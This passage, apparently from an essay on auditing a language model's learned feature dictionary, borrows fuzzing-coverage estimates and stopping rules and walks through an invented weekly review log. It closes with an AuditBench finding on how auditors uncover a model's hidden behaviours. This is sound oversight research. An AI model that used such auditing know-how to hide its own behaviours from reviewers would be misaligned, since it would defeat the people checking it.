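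The samples from a fuzzer such as AFL are not independent, because it mutates inputs that have already reached new code. A single input can make a whole region of the program reachable. Ten minutes into the run, AFL had covered 70.5% of the code. Böhme's forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Despite this bias, Böhme found that the estimates generally improved as runs went on.

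Features are easier to sample than program inputs. The dictionary doesn't change while people read it, and a team can draw from it uniformly at random, so one discovery doesn't affect the next draw. But the estimate covers only what is in the dictionary, just as Böhme's covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate.

### A review log

A team can check whether the grouping and ranking are working by keeping a simple log. Before starting, the team should decide what counts as a useful finding, for example one that leads to a new test or changes a decision. The invented numbers below are for a team that spends 30 hours a week reading 200 ranked picks and 50 random ones.

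| Week | Groups opened | Later merged | Later split | Useful ranked picks, of 200 | Useful random picks, of 50 | Hours per useful finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 31 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 221 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 214 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 209 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

In the first week, reviewers merged 31 groups because they kept finding the same idea in separate groups. The threshold was too strict, so the team loosened it. Merges then fell, with few additional splits. A rise in splits would have been more worrying, because it would have meant the tool was combining different features. The team would then have had to tighten the threshold and reopen finished groups.

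The ranking worked well at first. In week 1, 6% of ranked picks were useful, compared with one in 200 random picks (0.5%) over the whole month. By week 4, the two rates were equal, so the ranking no longer saved any time. If random picks had done better from the start, the team would have had reason to suspect that the ranking favoured noise or well-understood features. Such comparisons have to run for a long time, because one more useful find can double a rate this low.

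Each ranked pick opened one group, so the other nine groups in week 4 came from the 50 random picks. Nine out of 50 is 18%, so about that share of features still lies in groups nobody has opened. The team has exhausted its ranking and should try another before it gives up.

### When to stop

Holmes and Groce's rule for compiler bugs was to stop after five to ten tests in a row with nothing new. For features, this could end the search much too early. If each randomly chosen feature has a 12.5% chance of belonging to a new group, ten in a row will include no new group about 26% of the time, and five in a row about 51% of the time.

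Setting limits in advance is safer. A team might stop when a second ranking does no better than random picks, the Good-Turing estimate is below 5%, and a planned sample of rejected features contains nothing of interest. It should also fix the sample sizes beforehand, because someone who checks after every feature and stops when the results look good will get overly optimistic bounds.

Even then, 5% of 11.7 million live features is 585,000, and a dangerous one could be among them. Stopping means only that the next hour is better spent elsewhere. In AuditBench, the most successful tools prompted the model in varied ways and did not use its features. A team that needs 30 hours of reading for each useful finding should probably spend the next 30 on such prompts, and return to the dictionary when the prompts reveal a behaviour to search for.
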